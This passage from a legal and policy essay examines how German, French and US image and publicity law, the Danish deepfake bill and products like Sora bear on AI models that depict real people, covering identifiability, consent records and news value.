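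The full court declined to rehear the case in 1993, and Judge Alex Kozinski dissented. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "it's now a tort for advertisers to remind the public of a celebrity". He argued more broadly that creators always build on what came before them. "Overprotecting intellectual property is as harmful as underprotecting it," he wrote in a passage that Vogele (2004) reproduces in *Old Kozinski opinion*. The facts of the case support him, since the robot had none of White's own features and any hostess of that show would have stood beside the same board. But the joke worked only if viewers thought of White, and Samsung was using it to sell electronics.

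In French courts, the person must be identifiable but need not be famous. *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (Le Moullec, Robic and Perrin, 2025) explains that the French right to one's image covers a voice as well as a picture, including an imitated voice, if people can tell whose it is. A fake voice message from a village schoolteacher could therefore be covered in France if her pupils would recognise her. In the US, she could not rely on *Midler*, because she is not a well-known singer. In Germany, her claim would come under the general personality right, which a Berlin court has applied to a cloned voice.

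### What a model can check

A name in the prompt is the easiest sign to find, but the model needs context to interpret it. A request for a vintage Ford contains a surname but doesn't ask for a picture of a person. Many Germans are called Thomas Müller, so the model can tell that the user means the footballer only if the prompt mentions football or another detail that points to him. If the user asks for "Thomas Müller, tax adviser in Kassel", the model has probably never seen the man's face, and the picture will resemble him only by chance. A caption with his name and town could still lead readers to connect the invented scene with him, just as the name of the town helped readers identify the policeman. The model should therefore consider the picture together with any text the user plans to put beside it.

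An uploaded photograph of a face is a stronger sign that a request depicts an identifiable person. The model doesn't have to identify who it is, because a photograph nearly always shows a real person whom someone would recognise. Exceptions include a street scene with tiny figures and a photograph of an old painting. Current models tend to treat an AI-made portrait as showing nobody real, which is safe only if the portrait wasn't based on a real person's photo. A face with a bar or blur over the eyes should still count as identifiable. If the user asks for a new face, hair and build, so that nothing recognisable remains, the result no longer depicts the person in the photograph.

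Descriptions need more judgment. "The current French president" fits one person because of the office, and "the policeman who hit the pharmacist in that car park" does because of the event. Appearance alone rarely identifies anyone. A model has no data on how many red-bearded dentists live in a small town, and the face it generates will probably match none of them. A workable rule would treat a description as identifying someone if it includes a unique office or a specific real event, if it combines details such as job, workplace and town, or if the user indicates that the person exists, with phrases such as "my ex" or "a girl in my class".

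The remaining problem is accidental resemblance, as in the Munich case about the blurred photograph. A BMW worker was sure that Bild's website had shown him in an article about coronavirus infections at his factory. He said colleagues had mockingly asked whether he had informed on the company, and he claimed at least €7,000. But the photograph had been taken at another BMW plant more than 100 kilometres away, on a day when he was not there. The judges compared him with the man in the picture and found at most a slight similarity. He wore glasses at work, and the man apparently had none.

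The claimant lost mainly because he had failed to prove that he was the man in the photograph. A generated face doesn't belong to another real person, so a stranger who finds her double in an AI-made advertisement might have a better argument than he did. But no check on the prompt could have prevented the resemblance. *Midler* concerned deliberate imitation, and intent is a sensible test here too. The model should ignore a chance resemblance until someone points it out. If the user then writes "he looks just like my boss, put him in a prison uniform", the user intends the image to depict a real person. The AI company also needs to give people outside the conversation a way to complain.

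### Why private people are so hard to detect

A company can detect famous people because it already has material about them: names for its prompt filter, reference portraits for its output filter, and captioned photographs from which the model has probably learned their faces. Mistakes still happen. The system may refuse to edit a woman's own holiday photo because she looks like a film star, and a list compiled in California may omit a politician who is famous only in Senegal.

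None of these methods would identify a schoolteacher in Leipzig. Her name isn't on any list, and if a user uploads her photograph without comment, nothing in it reveals who she is. To recognise her, the company would need a database containing her face and almost everyone else's.

Such a database would intrude on privacy more than many of the pictures it was meant to prevent. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone, and prohibits processing it unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. A system that named the woman in a photograph when refusing a request could also reveal her identity to a stalker.

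A smaller, voluntary database might be easier to defend. People who feared abuse could enrol their faces, and the system would compare uploads only with theirs. But to find matches, the company would still have to scan the faces of people who had not enrolled, and most victims would not think of enrolling until the first fake appeared.

An uploaded photograph avoids much of this difficulty, because the policy rarely requires the person's name. For many decisions, it is enough to establish that the photograph shows a real person and that there is no evidence of their consent. The model can usually determine both from the photograph and the conversation. If a user uploads a photo of a woman at a bus stop and asks the model to remove her clothes, the decision is the same whether she is an actress or a neighbour.

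The same approach will sometimes treat public figures too strictly. If the model doesn't recognise a government minister in an uploaded photo, it may treat a political cartoon of the minister as if it showed a private person. The user can correct this by naming the minister, and the model can check whether the explanation is plausible.

### How wide the test should be

A narrow test would cover only depictions that people could mistake for the real person, much like the German court's approach to actors, while a broad test would cover anything that brings a real person to mind, as *White* nearly does. The two tests lead to different results for requests like these, before any exception applies.

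| Request | Narrow test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic video of Tina Turner singing a new song | Covered | Covered |
| Cloned voice of a village schoolteacher | Covered | Covered |
| Sexual cartoon of a named classmate | Not covered | Covered |
| Robot in a gown beside a game board | Not covered | Covered |
| Invented blonde game-show hostess | Not covered | Possibly covered |

The sexual cartoon is the clearest example of a request that the narrow test would wrongly allow. Everyone at the school would know whom it showed, even though nobody would take it for a photograph. The broad test would block it, but would also wrongly block requests such as the one for the invented hostess. Under that test, a cautious model could link almost any secret agent in a dinner jacket to some celebrity. Kozinski feared a similar effect on advertisers.

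Preminger and Kugler (2024), in *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon*, criticise American law for applying the same liability rules to every use of a likeness, from a photograph to an abstract evocation. They want a separate category with stricter rules for deepfakes, because these can replace a performer's work and falsify the record of a person's behaviour. They give the example of a fake video in which Taylor Swift, who has spoken against automatic weapons, advertises rifles. Such harms are a good reason to treat realistic depictions more strictly, but they don't show that the policy should exempt unrealistic ones.

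A test between the two seems best: whether someone who knows the person, seeing or hearing the result with its caption, would conclude that it is meant to depict that person. The test would count the person's own features, such as face, figure and voice, and any words that identify them, but not the costume or set that goes with a job. It would cover the classmate's cartoon, but would cover the robot only if the user named White. Realism would matter later, as a reason for stricter treatment. Companies that offer the model for advertising in California would need an additional rule for results that merely evoke a person, because they may still face claims there under *White*.

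When a request meets this threshold, the model should go on to consider consent and public interest. If it instead refused every request that depicted a recognisable person, even a moderate test would block most political cartoons. The test can also miss a musician who always performs in the same helmet, because the public may not know any of their other features. The company would have to add such performers to its list by hand.

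## Checking consent

A model can often fulfil a request to depict a real person, because that person may have agreed. Consent is a question of fact that requires little weighing of interests, but it is hard to check because the person depicted is almost never in the conversation. The model has to infer that person's wishes from a stored record, a remark by the user or nothing at all, and German, French and US law differ on what counts as agreement.

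### What counts as consent in the three laws

| | Germany (KUG) | France | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | None prescribed. Conduct can be enough, and payment for posing creates a presumption | Explicit agreement to a specified use | In writing, before the use |
| Scope | The purpose the person could recognise when agreeing | Only the agreed uses, which courts read strictly | Whatever the document covers |
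| Duration | No fixed limit | The agreement should state it | No fixed limit |
| Withdrawal | Only if circumstances have materially changed | The person can still oppose misleading or harmful uses | Depends on the contract |
| Transfer | The person can license uses but keeps the right | The person can license uses but keeps the right | The person can license uses. Tennessee also allows outright sale |

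Of the three legal systems, German law has the loosest rules on how consent must be given. Someone who stops to answer a television reporter's question consents to the broadcast by doing so, without signing anything. That consent covers only uses the person could expect, so the broadcaster could not sell the clip for a shampoo advertisement.

French courts require more detailed consent. *When a French Influencer's Image Becomes an AI Experiment* (2025), by the French law firm DDG, explains that consent must cover the purpose, duration and context of a use, and that any use beyond those limits is unlawful. New York's 1903 statute, now sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law, is the strictest about form because it requires written consent, but it applies only to advertising and trade.

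Implied consent is little help to a model. It depends on how a person behaved in front of a camera, and a photograph of a smiling woman shows at most that she agreed to the photograph, not to a new picture in which she smokes or campaigns for a party.

Withdrawal of consent causes the most trouble in practice. In 2019 and 2020, a German posted four business interviews with another man on YouTube, with that man's consent. Later in 2020 the interviewee withdrew his consent and demanded their deletion. The regional court in Koblenz refused. It held that under the KUG people can withdraw consent to publication only in exceptional cases, when the circumstances have materially changed, and that he had pointed to no such change. On 31 July 2024 the appeal court in the same city found that his appeal had no prospect of success, as National Law Review's *Decision by German Higher Regional Court Koblenz*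 (2024) reports.

The GDPR lets people withdraw consent to data processing at any time, but the regional court thought this made no difference because the KUG is the more specific law. The appeal court added that the publisher could rely on the business relationship between the two men instead of consent. Both points are debatable. According to the National Law Review, the main view since 2018 had been that the KUG takes precedence over the GDPR only for traditional media, and these videos served mainly commercial purposes.

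An AI company would be unwise to rely on the Koblenz ruling, because the company's work is even further from journalism and the case concerned four finished videos. People who withdraw permission for an AI copy of themselves mainly want to stop new videos, which is much less of a burden on a company than recalling old ones.

### Contracts for digital replicas

A person can sign a written contract that satisfies New York's statute and still have little idea of what she has allowed. A film extra may sign standard terms that permit "all digital uses" and later find that the studio has relied on those terms to replace work it would otherwise have hired her to do. California and New York have both legislated against such clauses, California in section 927 of its Labor Code (Assembly Bill 2602) and New York in a very similar rule, section 5-302 of its General Obligations Law. Both sections cover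 contracts for personal or professional services and apply to new performances recorded since 1 January 2025.

A clause is unenforceable under these laws if it meets three conditions together:

1. It allows the other party to create and use a digital replica, meaning a computer-made imitation realistic enough for people to take it for the person, in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
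2. It does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms set out clearly in a signed document, nor a union whose collective agreement deals with replicas.

The laws protect less than they first appear to, because a clause is unenforceable only if it fails on every point. A vague clause is still enforceable if a lawyer negotiated it, and so is a sufficiently specific clause signed by an actor who had no adviser. Neither statute applies to a stranger who uploads the actor's photograph, because the stranger and the actor have no contract for services. But the second condition provides a useful test for any record of consent: whether it describes the use specifically enough for the person to have foreseen this request.

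Permission for one purpose can easily be treated as permission for another. Rothman calls a deepfake "deceptively-authorized" if someone has legal permission to make it but the person shown never knowingly approved that use. She discusses *Lehrman v. Lovo*, in which two voice actors sued a company that had paid them for recordings. They say the company told them the recordings were for "research purposes only", then cloned their voices and told customers that the clones were authorised. In 2025 a federal court in New York let their claims under the state's privacy statute proceed.

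The same thing could happen to people who have never worked as performers. Rothman notes that the terms of X and Instagram already license the companies to modify whatever users upload. She also criticises the NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2025 that would create a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas. The bill would permit ten-year licences with what she considers too few limits. If she is right, a studio's or platform's statement that it "has the rights" to a face is weak evidence of what the person wants.

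### Consent for children

German courts generally require the parents' consent to publish a child's picture, and also the child's once the child is mature enough to judge the matter, often at about fourteen. In France, a law of February 2024 makes both parents jointly responsible for protecting their child's image and requires them to involve the child according to age and maturity. New York's statute accepts written consent from a parent or guardian. In 1983 the state's highest court ruled that the actress Brooke Shields could not revoke the consents her mother had signed for photographs taken when Shields was ten.

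The GDPR adds a minimum age for online services that rely on a child's own consent to process data. The minimum is sixteen, but member states can set it as low as thirteen. France chose fifteen, while Germany kept sixteen. A fifteen-year-old in France could therefore enrol her own face with an online service, but in Germany she would need her parents' approval.

A model can't determine whether an adult who uploads a child's photograph is the child's parent, whether the other parent agrees, or what the child thinks. Family pictures are among the most common and harmless things people want to edit, so a policy should allow ordinary edits, such as removing a stranger from the background of a beach photo, without requiring proof of parenthood. It should prohibit building a reusable copy of a child's face or voice, even with a parent's permission, because the copy may still affect the child long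 after the parent stops using it.

### Denmark's proposal and the objection to owning a face

Denmark plans to protect people against deepfakes through its Copyright Act. Under the proposal, nobody could share a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. The first draft, translated in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), covered everyone, including foreign nationals.

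That draft would have taken effect on 31 March 2026, but in January the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), expected the law in July instead. The European Commission sent comments on 3 February, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). July passed without a law, and in October the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, put forward a new bill. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year, though The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) noted that parliament still had to approve it. In December, the lawyer Peter Gustav Olson was already calling it a law in *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (2026). A company should confirm that the act has passed before treating it as binding.

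Under the Danish bill, satire, parody and political or social criticism would stay lawful unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

Benabou objects to using intellectual property for this purpose. She argues that it rewards creative work or investment, and nobody has created their own face. France's highest civil court applied similar reasoning when it refused to treat a schoolteacher as a performer merely because the documentary *Être et avoir* showed him teaching. Benabou also fears that the right would turn people into commodities, since owners can license or sell intellectual property. A father might sell his children's likenesses. Social networks, whose terms already grant them broad licences over whatever users post, could make avatars of their members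 without asking again or paying. She also asks who would still photograph an event if each of the ten thousand people there owned such a right.

The proposal's defenders mainly answer that it would get fakes removed faster. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, but the notice must explain precisely why the content is illegal. EPRS describes the Danish approach as a firmer legal basis for such notices. A victim could point to one provision instead of arguing about the limits of privacy. The Danish government adds that platforms respond better to intellectual property claims than to complaints about personality rights. Rønde (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, argues on principle that people should not lose control over their identities just because impersonation has become easy and convincing.

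Benabou calls the argument about platforms fallacious, because even copyright holders struggle with the platforms' changing practices. The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz thinks Denmark has the right idea but the wrong legal framework. Kulturudvalget's *Spørgsmål 26*, a parliamentary question about his criticism, asked the minister why a bill against sharing imitations belonged in copyright law, which traditionally helps people share works through licences and payment. Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry, said in 2025 that the rules would apply only in Denmark, so a video that a platform removes there could remain visible in other countries.

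The defenders argue persuasively that a clear prohibition is needed, but that need does not justify a right that people can sell. A takedown notice would work just as well if the right always stayed with the person depicted. If the final Danish text rules out a sale, much of Benabou's objection no longer applies. An AI model's policy can avoid the problem in any country by accepting only consent given by the person depicted and ignoring claims from companies that have bought or licensed the person's rights in general terms.

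### Sora and consent as a product feature

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to build consent into a product. Its video app Sora, launched on 30 September 2025, had a feature first called cameos and later characters. Users made a short recording of their face and voice, which helped OpenAI check that a live person was enrolling and gave the system a likeness to copy. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised that each user alone would decide who could use their character and could revoke access at any time. Users could see and delete every video in which their character appeared, including other people's unpublished drafts. OpenAI also said it took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not enrolled.

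These measures failed within weeks. Users made videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his consent, and he alerted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In October 2025 Cranston, the union, OpenAI and leading talent agencies issued a joint statement. Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* reports that OpenAI announced an opt-in policy giving everyone, including performers, the right to decide whether and how others could simulate them. The company also backed the NO FAKES Act, and the union and agencies said they were grateful that it had listened.

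DDG describes this as a move from an opt-out system to a strict opt-in one. But OpenAI had already promised in its launch rules to use a person's likeness only with consent. On that reading, the written rule was sound but OpenAI's system wrongly allowed the Cranston videos, and restating the rule could not by itself prevent more such errors.

In late October 2025, the French YouTuber Thibaud Delapart, known as Tibo InShape, consented to the use of his face and voice in Sora as part of an experimental collaboration, with few restrictions on who could use them. By 28 October, hundreds of videos of his digital double had appeared on TikTok and X. Some were playful parodies, while others showed him delivering racist or misogynistic messages he had never spoken.

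A system that checked only whether Delapart had agreed would have allowed all of these videos. A French court would probably reach a different result. As DDG explains, permission on a platform like Sora is not a general waiver, and hateful or degrading uses remain unlawful despite it. Someone who agrees to appear in strangers' jokes has not agreed to be shown making racist remarks. A consent feature therefore needs limits that apply even when a user has opened their character to everyone. By March 2026, Sora had added similar limits, but people had to turn them on. These settings limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations.

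That month OpenAI also relaxed its rule on proof. Under *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos after attesting, without having to provide evidence, that everyone shown had consented. To compensate, OpenAI restricted the content of these videos more tightly than it did for enrolled characters, set further limits for images of children, and added a watermark whenever users shared the videos. It seems sensible to permit less when the proof is weaker. But a cousin in an uploaded photograph might never learn that a video existed, while people who had enrolled could see videos of themselves.

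OpenAI withdrew Sora on 26 April 2026, about a month after announcing the attestation rule, so there was little time to learn how often users attested falsely.

### What revocation can undo

Users can easily misunderstand a promise that they can revoke access at any time. In *Illusions of Control*, an article in the symposium issue *Deepfakes*, the lawyer Makena Binker Cosen (2026) examines consumer services that let people copy their own voice, face or way of writing. Many of these services check consent carefully at sign-up, for example by sending a one-time code or asking the user to read a statement aloud on camera. But they may also ask at sign-up for permission to use the recordings to improve the company's models, and that permission can continue after the customer loses interest in the service.

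A user who later wants to keep the copy of her voice but stop her recordings from being used for training may find that she has to accept both or leave. Deleting the account typically disables the copy and may remove the stored recordings. It doesn't necessarily remove what other models have already learned from them, and Binker Cosen stresses that users have no practical way to check. Even a lawsuit may not help, because a claimant usually has to survive an early motion to dismiss before she can see the company's internal systems.

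Her analysis concerns people who copied themselves willingly, so it probably understates the difficulty for people whose likeness someone else uploaded. It also shows that a company can reliably promise to stop producing new pictures of a person. The company should not promise to remove a face from a model unless it has a way to do so. It should ask separately for permission to train on enrolment recordings.

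### Consent with conditions

Most permissions have conditions. A singer may allow fans to use her voice in their own songs but not in advertisements, or only for one summer. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that checks such conditions each time a user makes a request. Researchers at Sony AI developed it mainly for music and other creative work, but it also covers voices and likenesses.

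In this system, one AI agent reads the request and identifies the people and works it refers to. A second looks them up in a consent registry, a database where rights holders record what they allow. It then compares the request with those conditions and either permits the generation or explains what the user could change. Rights holders can set time limits, amend or revoke their consent, and see reports of who has asked. The system treats anyone missing from the registry as having refused consent.

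The paper's example is the musician Grimes, who has let people use her voice on certain terms. A user asks for Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. The registry shows that Grimes permits users to combine her voice with their own recordings and lyrics, but it lists no permission for using it on someone else's song. The system therefore refuses and suggests a use she does allow. If Grimes could only answer yes or no, the system would either wrongly allow this request or wrongly block users who have their own songs.

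Hutiri and colleagues propose a design and illustrate it with an example, but they acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately such a system could verify consent. They also leave open who should run the registry and how it would work across countries with different laws.

The design would cause two problems if a company adopted it for likenesses generally. First, the paper treats consent as implicit when the user supplies original material, such as the user's own photo. That is reasonable for a selfie, but a photo the user took of a classmate is also original material, and the classmate hasn't agreed to anything. Second, the design refuses requests by default when the person isn't in the registry. That suits requests to use a singer's voice, but it would let politicians block cartoons of themselves by staying out of the registry. The registry should therefore apply only to requests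 for which the law or the policy requires consent.

### A consent rule for a model

The rule below applies to living adults when nothing else, such as news value or satire, already justifies the picture. A minister, for example, can't prevent a caricature by refusing consent. The columns range from harmless edits, such as brightening a group photo, through ordinary invented scenes, such as a colleague in a police uniform, to uses that could do real damage.

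| What the model knows | Harmless edit | Ordinary invented scene | Cloned voice, advertisement or embarrassing scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verified record covers the use | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| The user claims consent | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Nobody has mentioned consent | Allow | Ask | Refuse |
| The person has refused | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The person has withdrawn consent | Refuse from then on | Refuse from then on | Refuse from then on |

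Proof of consent should be a record that the product itself created or checked, such as a live enrolment linked to a list of permitted users and uses. A screenshot of a friendly message or a scanned release form is only the user's claim, because the model can't authenticate either and can easily generate both. The record must also describe the kind of use requested. Delapart's general permission would cover a video of him lifting a car, but not one in which he insults immigrants. Sexual images need even stricter treatment, and consent from a dead person's heirs raises separate problems.

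An unsupported claim of consent changes the outcome only in the middle column. If a user says that her father would love to see himself riding a dinosaur on his birthday card, she is probably right, and if she isn't, he can complain when he gets it. If a user falsely claims that a colleague agreed to a voice clone, the clone could be used to defraud the colleague's family of their savings. The model should not rely on the user's word alone when the person depicted may be unable to undo the result.

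Few people mention consent when they ask for help with a photo. If the model asked every time, users would soon learn to answer yes without thinking, so it should ask only when it is about to invent a scene and the answer could change its decision. Asking can help even when the model can't verify the reply. For example, a user may say that the picture is a prank and the colleague it shows mustn't find out, which the model should treat as evidence that the colleague hasn't agreed.

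A user's report that someone refused to be depicted deserves more trust than a report that they agreed. A user who writes "she told me not to, but do it anyway" has little reason to invent a refusal that counts against their own request. The model should still take that refusal into account if the user rephrases the request or claims a minute later that she has changed her mind.

When a person withdraws consent, the company has to update the consent record, because the model doesn't otherwise have that information. The system has to check the record before making each new picture, including when a user edits an old draft. The company should also delete unpublished drafts and take down the copies it hosts, unless a specific contract gives someone the right to keep using a finished work. It can do little about videos that users have already posted elsewhere, and it should tell people so before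 they enrol.

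## Judging news value and public debate

To decide whether a picture's news value justifies publishing it without the person's consent, European judges weigh private life against free expression using a list of factors. American judges leave most of this decision to editors. Both have worked mainly with photographs, which record something that happened. A model's pictures are invented, so an AI company also has to decide whether they can have news value.

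### How Princess Caroline changed the German test

Until 2004, German courts placed a few very famous people in a category called "figures of contemporary society par excellence". These people had to accept photographs of almost anything they did outside their homes unless they had withdrawn to a secluded place. Princess Caroline of Monaco, who later married Prince Ernst August von Hannover, had fought magazines in court since the early 1990s. Under this rule she lost her challenges to pictures of herself on horseback, shopping, and at a market with her bodyguard. Other photographs, apparently taken in secret from several hundred metres away, showed her tripping over an obstacle at a beach club.

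IRIS's *Case of von Hannover v. Germany* reports that in June 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Germany had failed to protect Caroline's private life. The Court thought the category might suit politicians exercising official functions, but Caroline exercised none, and the public was interested in her only because of her family. The seclusion rule also gave her little help. She said she had to keep a record of her every movement in case she needed to prove where a photographer had caught her. The judges based their decision mainly on whether the pictures and articles contributed to a debate of general interest, and found that these only satisfied curiosity. In *Case of Von Hannover v. Germany*, Judge Cabral Barreto (2004) accepted the result but not all of the reasoning, because he considered Caroline a public figure.

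Germany's Federal Court of Justice responded with what it calls graduated protection. Judges used to ask whether the person belonged to contemporary history. Under section 23(1) of the KUG, they now ask whether the report concerns an event of contemporary history, a term they read broadly enough that it can include entertainment. But the less a picture informs the public, the more weight judges give to privacy, and privacy generally outweighs readers' wish for entertainment. Section 23(2) can still bar a newsworthy picture, for instance if the photographer worked in secret.

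Armbrüster illustrates how fine the distinctions can be with the case of the politician Heide Simonis. Photographers took pictures of her shopping on the day she lost her government post and again the day after. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice allowed the pictures from the first day, because they showed how she handled her defeat, but not those from the second. To apply the same distinction, a model asked for a picture of a politician shopping would need information about what had happened to her that day.

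### Three holiday photographs

Caroline and her husband sued again over three pictures in the magazine *Frau im Spiegel*, which led to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Von Hannover v. Germany (no. 2)* (2012). The first picture, from 2002, showed the couple walking in St. Moritz and accompanied an article about the poor health of Caroline's father, Prince Rainier, and how his children took turns looking after him. The second, from 2003, showed another walk there and illustrated an article called "Royal fun in the snow". The third, from 2004, showed them in a chair lift and accompanied an article about the upcoming Rose Ball in Monaco and a birthday party.

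Hamburg's regional court banned all three pictures, and the city's appeal court allowed all three. The Federal Court of Justice then allowed only the one from 2002. The Federal Constitutional Court and the European Court both accepted that result. The European judges considered five factors:

1. **Contribution to a debate of general interest.** The 2002 picture contributed through the article on Prince Rainier's illness. The other two did not.
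2. **How well known the person is, and the subject of the report.** The couple were public figures, but German courts count a celebrity's holiday as part of the core of private life.
3. **The person's earlier conduct.** The couple said they had never sought publicity for their private life. In any case, people who have cooperated with the press before don't lose all protection.
4. **Content, form and consequences.** A walk along a street in winter was not offensive.
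5. **How the photographer took the picture.** The couple complained of constant harassment but had not given the German courts evidence of it for these pictures.

Only the first factor clearly separated the permitted picture from the others. The Federal Court of Justice accepted that this picture contained no news itself. The text gave it information value, because the public could take an interest in a ruling prince's illness and in how his children combined their duty to him with their wish for a holiday. The Rose Ball was possibly newsworthy too, but the chair-lift picture had nothing to do with it. The publisher also argued that readers were interested in Caroline's fashionable ski suit. The Constitutional Court did not accept this as a public interest, and noted that the article had never mentioned the suit.

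The couple argued that a magazine could justify almost any picture of them by adding a few sentences, since even a ski trip could be reported as news of their absence from the sick prince's side. The German judges answered that an article written merely as a pretext for a photograph contributes nothing to public opinion. That principle is sensible, but a pretext is hard to prove, and it would be even harder for a model to detect because anyone can mention a newsworthy event in a prompt.

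The 2012 judgment supports the permitted picture less strongly than it may seem. The European Court requires strong reasons to overrule national courts that have weighed the right factors. It found the German courts' assessment reasonable but did not decide that every court must reach the same one.

### Accuracy, and photographs as evidence

On the same day, the European Court of Human Rights decided *Axel Springer v. Germany*, which concerned two articles in the newspaper *Bild* about a television actor's arrest and conviction for a drug offence. He was best known for playing a police superintendent, which increased the public's interest in his arrest. The court added two factors to the list: the severity of the publisher's penalty, and how the journalists had obtained their information and whether it was true. Free expression protects reporting on matters of general interest only if journalists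 act in good faith and "on an accurate factual basis". Twelve of the seventeen judges found that Germany had violated *Bild*'s rights. According to IRIS, they were concerned that the injunctions against the articles could discourage other reporting.

Nicole Coste, the mother of Prince Albert of Monaco's secret son, gave *Paris Match* an interview and photographs of the prince holding the child. French courts ordered the publisher to pay €50,000 over the article, reasoning that the boy could not inherit the throne and that no public debate existed. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *Couderc and Hachette Filipacchi Associés v. France* (2015). It reasoned that the existence of a ruler's only known child matters in a hereditary monarchy, and that the press may start a public debate as well as join one. Although the article contained many private details, the court found it sufficient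 that the article could contribute to such a debate.

The photographs showed the prince in private, and he had not consented to their publication. But Coste had been unable to obtain the official document recognising her son, so she had no other evidence for her account. The judges held that publication could be justified because the pictures made her account more credible. They also allowed magazines to present a story attractively, as long as the presentation did not distort the facts or mislead readers. A generated picture of the prince with a baby might have looked just as convincing, but it would have failed on both points because it would not have been evidence for her account.

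### Dignity and the victims of attacks

French courts give the press fairly wide freedom to show people caught up in news events. In July 1995 a bomb exploded at the Saint-Michel station in Paris, and *Paris Match* published a photograph of an injured woman. The Paris appeal court thought the magazine should have made her unrecognisable. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2001), overturned that decision, holding that publishers may show people involved in an event as long as they respect human dignity. The photograph met that condition because it was neither sensational nor indecent.

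Two months earlier the same court had ruled against the press. In 1998 an assassin had shot Claude Érignac, the prefect who represented the French state in Corsica, in a street in Ajaccio. *Paris Match* and another magazine, *VSD*, printed a photograph that clearly showed his body and face. The Cour de cassation (2000) held that the picture violated human dignity. Gridel, who was a judge at the court, writes in *Retour sur l'image du préfet assassiné* (2001) that the limit applies to images that degrade a person and add nothing to the information in the text.

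Voorhoof (2007), in *Case of Hachette Filipacchi Associés (Paris-Match) v. France*, reports that Érignac's widow and children had objected to the display of his bloodied body. The European Court accepted the French ruling in 2007, but Vajic dissented. In *Case of Hachette Filipacchi Associes v. France*, she wrote that often "the picture makes the news", and she disagreed with the majority because television had already shown the photograph and the killers had chosen Érignac because of the office he held.

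The European Court accepted a similar restriction in 2016, as described in *Case Law, Strasbourg, Société de Conception de Presse v France* (Tomlinson, 2016). In 2006, kidnappers held and tortured Ilan Halimi, 23, for 24 days, and he died of his injuries. They had sent his family a photograph of him in shackles with a ransom demand. When the magazine *Choc* published the photograph, a French court ordered the publisher to black it out. The European Court found that this order did not violate free expression.

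These cases do not amount to a ban on pictures of crime victims. Ruet's *L'article 38, alinéa 3 de la loi du 29 juillet 1881* discusses a ruling issued the same day as the Saint-Michel decision, in a case where *France-Soir* had shown a wounded person after a bombing. The criminal judges held that an old press-law ban on publishing the circumstances of certain crimes was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

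It is hard to say exactly why the injured woman's picture was lawful and the dead prefect's was not, but a model can apply the clearest part of the distinction by recognising requests to show a real victim dead, dying or under torture. Vajic's objection is strong for a real photograph, which may be the only record of what happened, but it does not justify a generated picture, which cannot add a fact to the text. A policy should therefore prohibit realistic pictures of this kind even when the crime is clearly news.

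### What American editors may do

A New York court requires much less of a publisher. A photograph in an article on a matter of public interest needs only a "real relationship" to the article, as long as the article is not an advertisement in disguise. Courts there interpret "public interest" very broadly, to include fashion, entertainment and advice columns.

In *Finger v. Omni* (1990), a science magazine ran a photograph of Joseph and Ida Finger and their six children with an item about caffeine and sperm in fertility research. The family had not consented and had nothing to do with the research. New York's highest court ruled for the magazine because a photograph of a large family had a real relationship to fertility.

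The same court went further in *Messenger v. Gruner + Jahr* (2000). Jamie Messenger, a 14-year-old model, had posed for the magazine *YM* without a parent's written consent. The editors used the pictures with an advice column about another girl's letter describing her experience of drink and sex, and readers could easily have thought Messenger wrote the letter. A jury awarded her $100,000, but the state's highest court held that a person has no claim under New York's privacy statute if the photograph has a real relationship to a newsworthy column, even if it creates a false impression of that person.

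American editors also have more freedom in how they obtain pictures. In *Howell v. New York Post* (1993), a photographer trespassed on the grounds of a psychiatric hospital and used a telephoto lens to photograph a well-known patient walking beside another patient, Pamela Howell. Howell sued and lost. Armbrüster reports the opposite result in Germany, where a Cologne court prohibited pictures of the weather presenter Jörg Kachelmann in a prison yard, although he was awaiting trial on a serious charge. In 2018 the European Court agreed that the pictures contributed nothing to the reporting.

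New York's courts are stricter about invention. In *Spahn v. Messner*, the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn sued over a children's biography whose author had made up conversations, thoughts and even a military decoration. Most of this flattered Spahn, but he still won $10,000 and an order against the book. The state's highest court upheld the result in 1967, after the US Supreme Court had told it to reconsider the case. The exception for newsworthy material did not protect a largely fictional biography presented as fact.

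Christopher Porco, who murdered his father, tried to use this rule against a film the Lifetime channel made about the case in 2013. A judge barred the broadcast, but an appeal court soon lifted the order. In 2017 an appeal court let Porco's claim continue because he alleged that the film was substantially fictional. He lost in 2021, when the court held that the First Amendment barred the claim. In *From Merchandise to Movies*, Sheffner (2026) uses the eight years of litigation to show how a weak claim can burden speech. He is a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association and thinks the right of publicity has no place in films, books or news. *Spahn* is hard to reconcile with that view. Together, the two New York cases allow dramatised scenes in a broadly true account, but not an invented life sold as a biography.

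### Can an invented picture inform anyone?

The case against invented pictures starts with the information a photograph can add. A photograph can show something that neither the photographer nor the editor knew, and it can support a disputed account, as Coste's pictures did. According to a paper of the Assemblée nationale, a French rule stops people from objecting to a picture of themselves if the public has a legitimate interest in the information it carries and the use is proportionate and respects their dignity. A generated picture carries no information about the event beyond what someone put into the prompt or the model had already learned.

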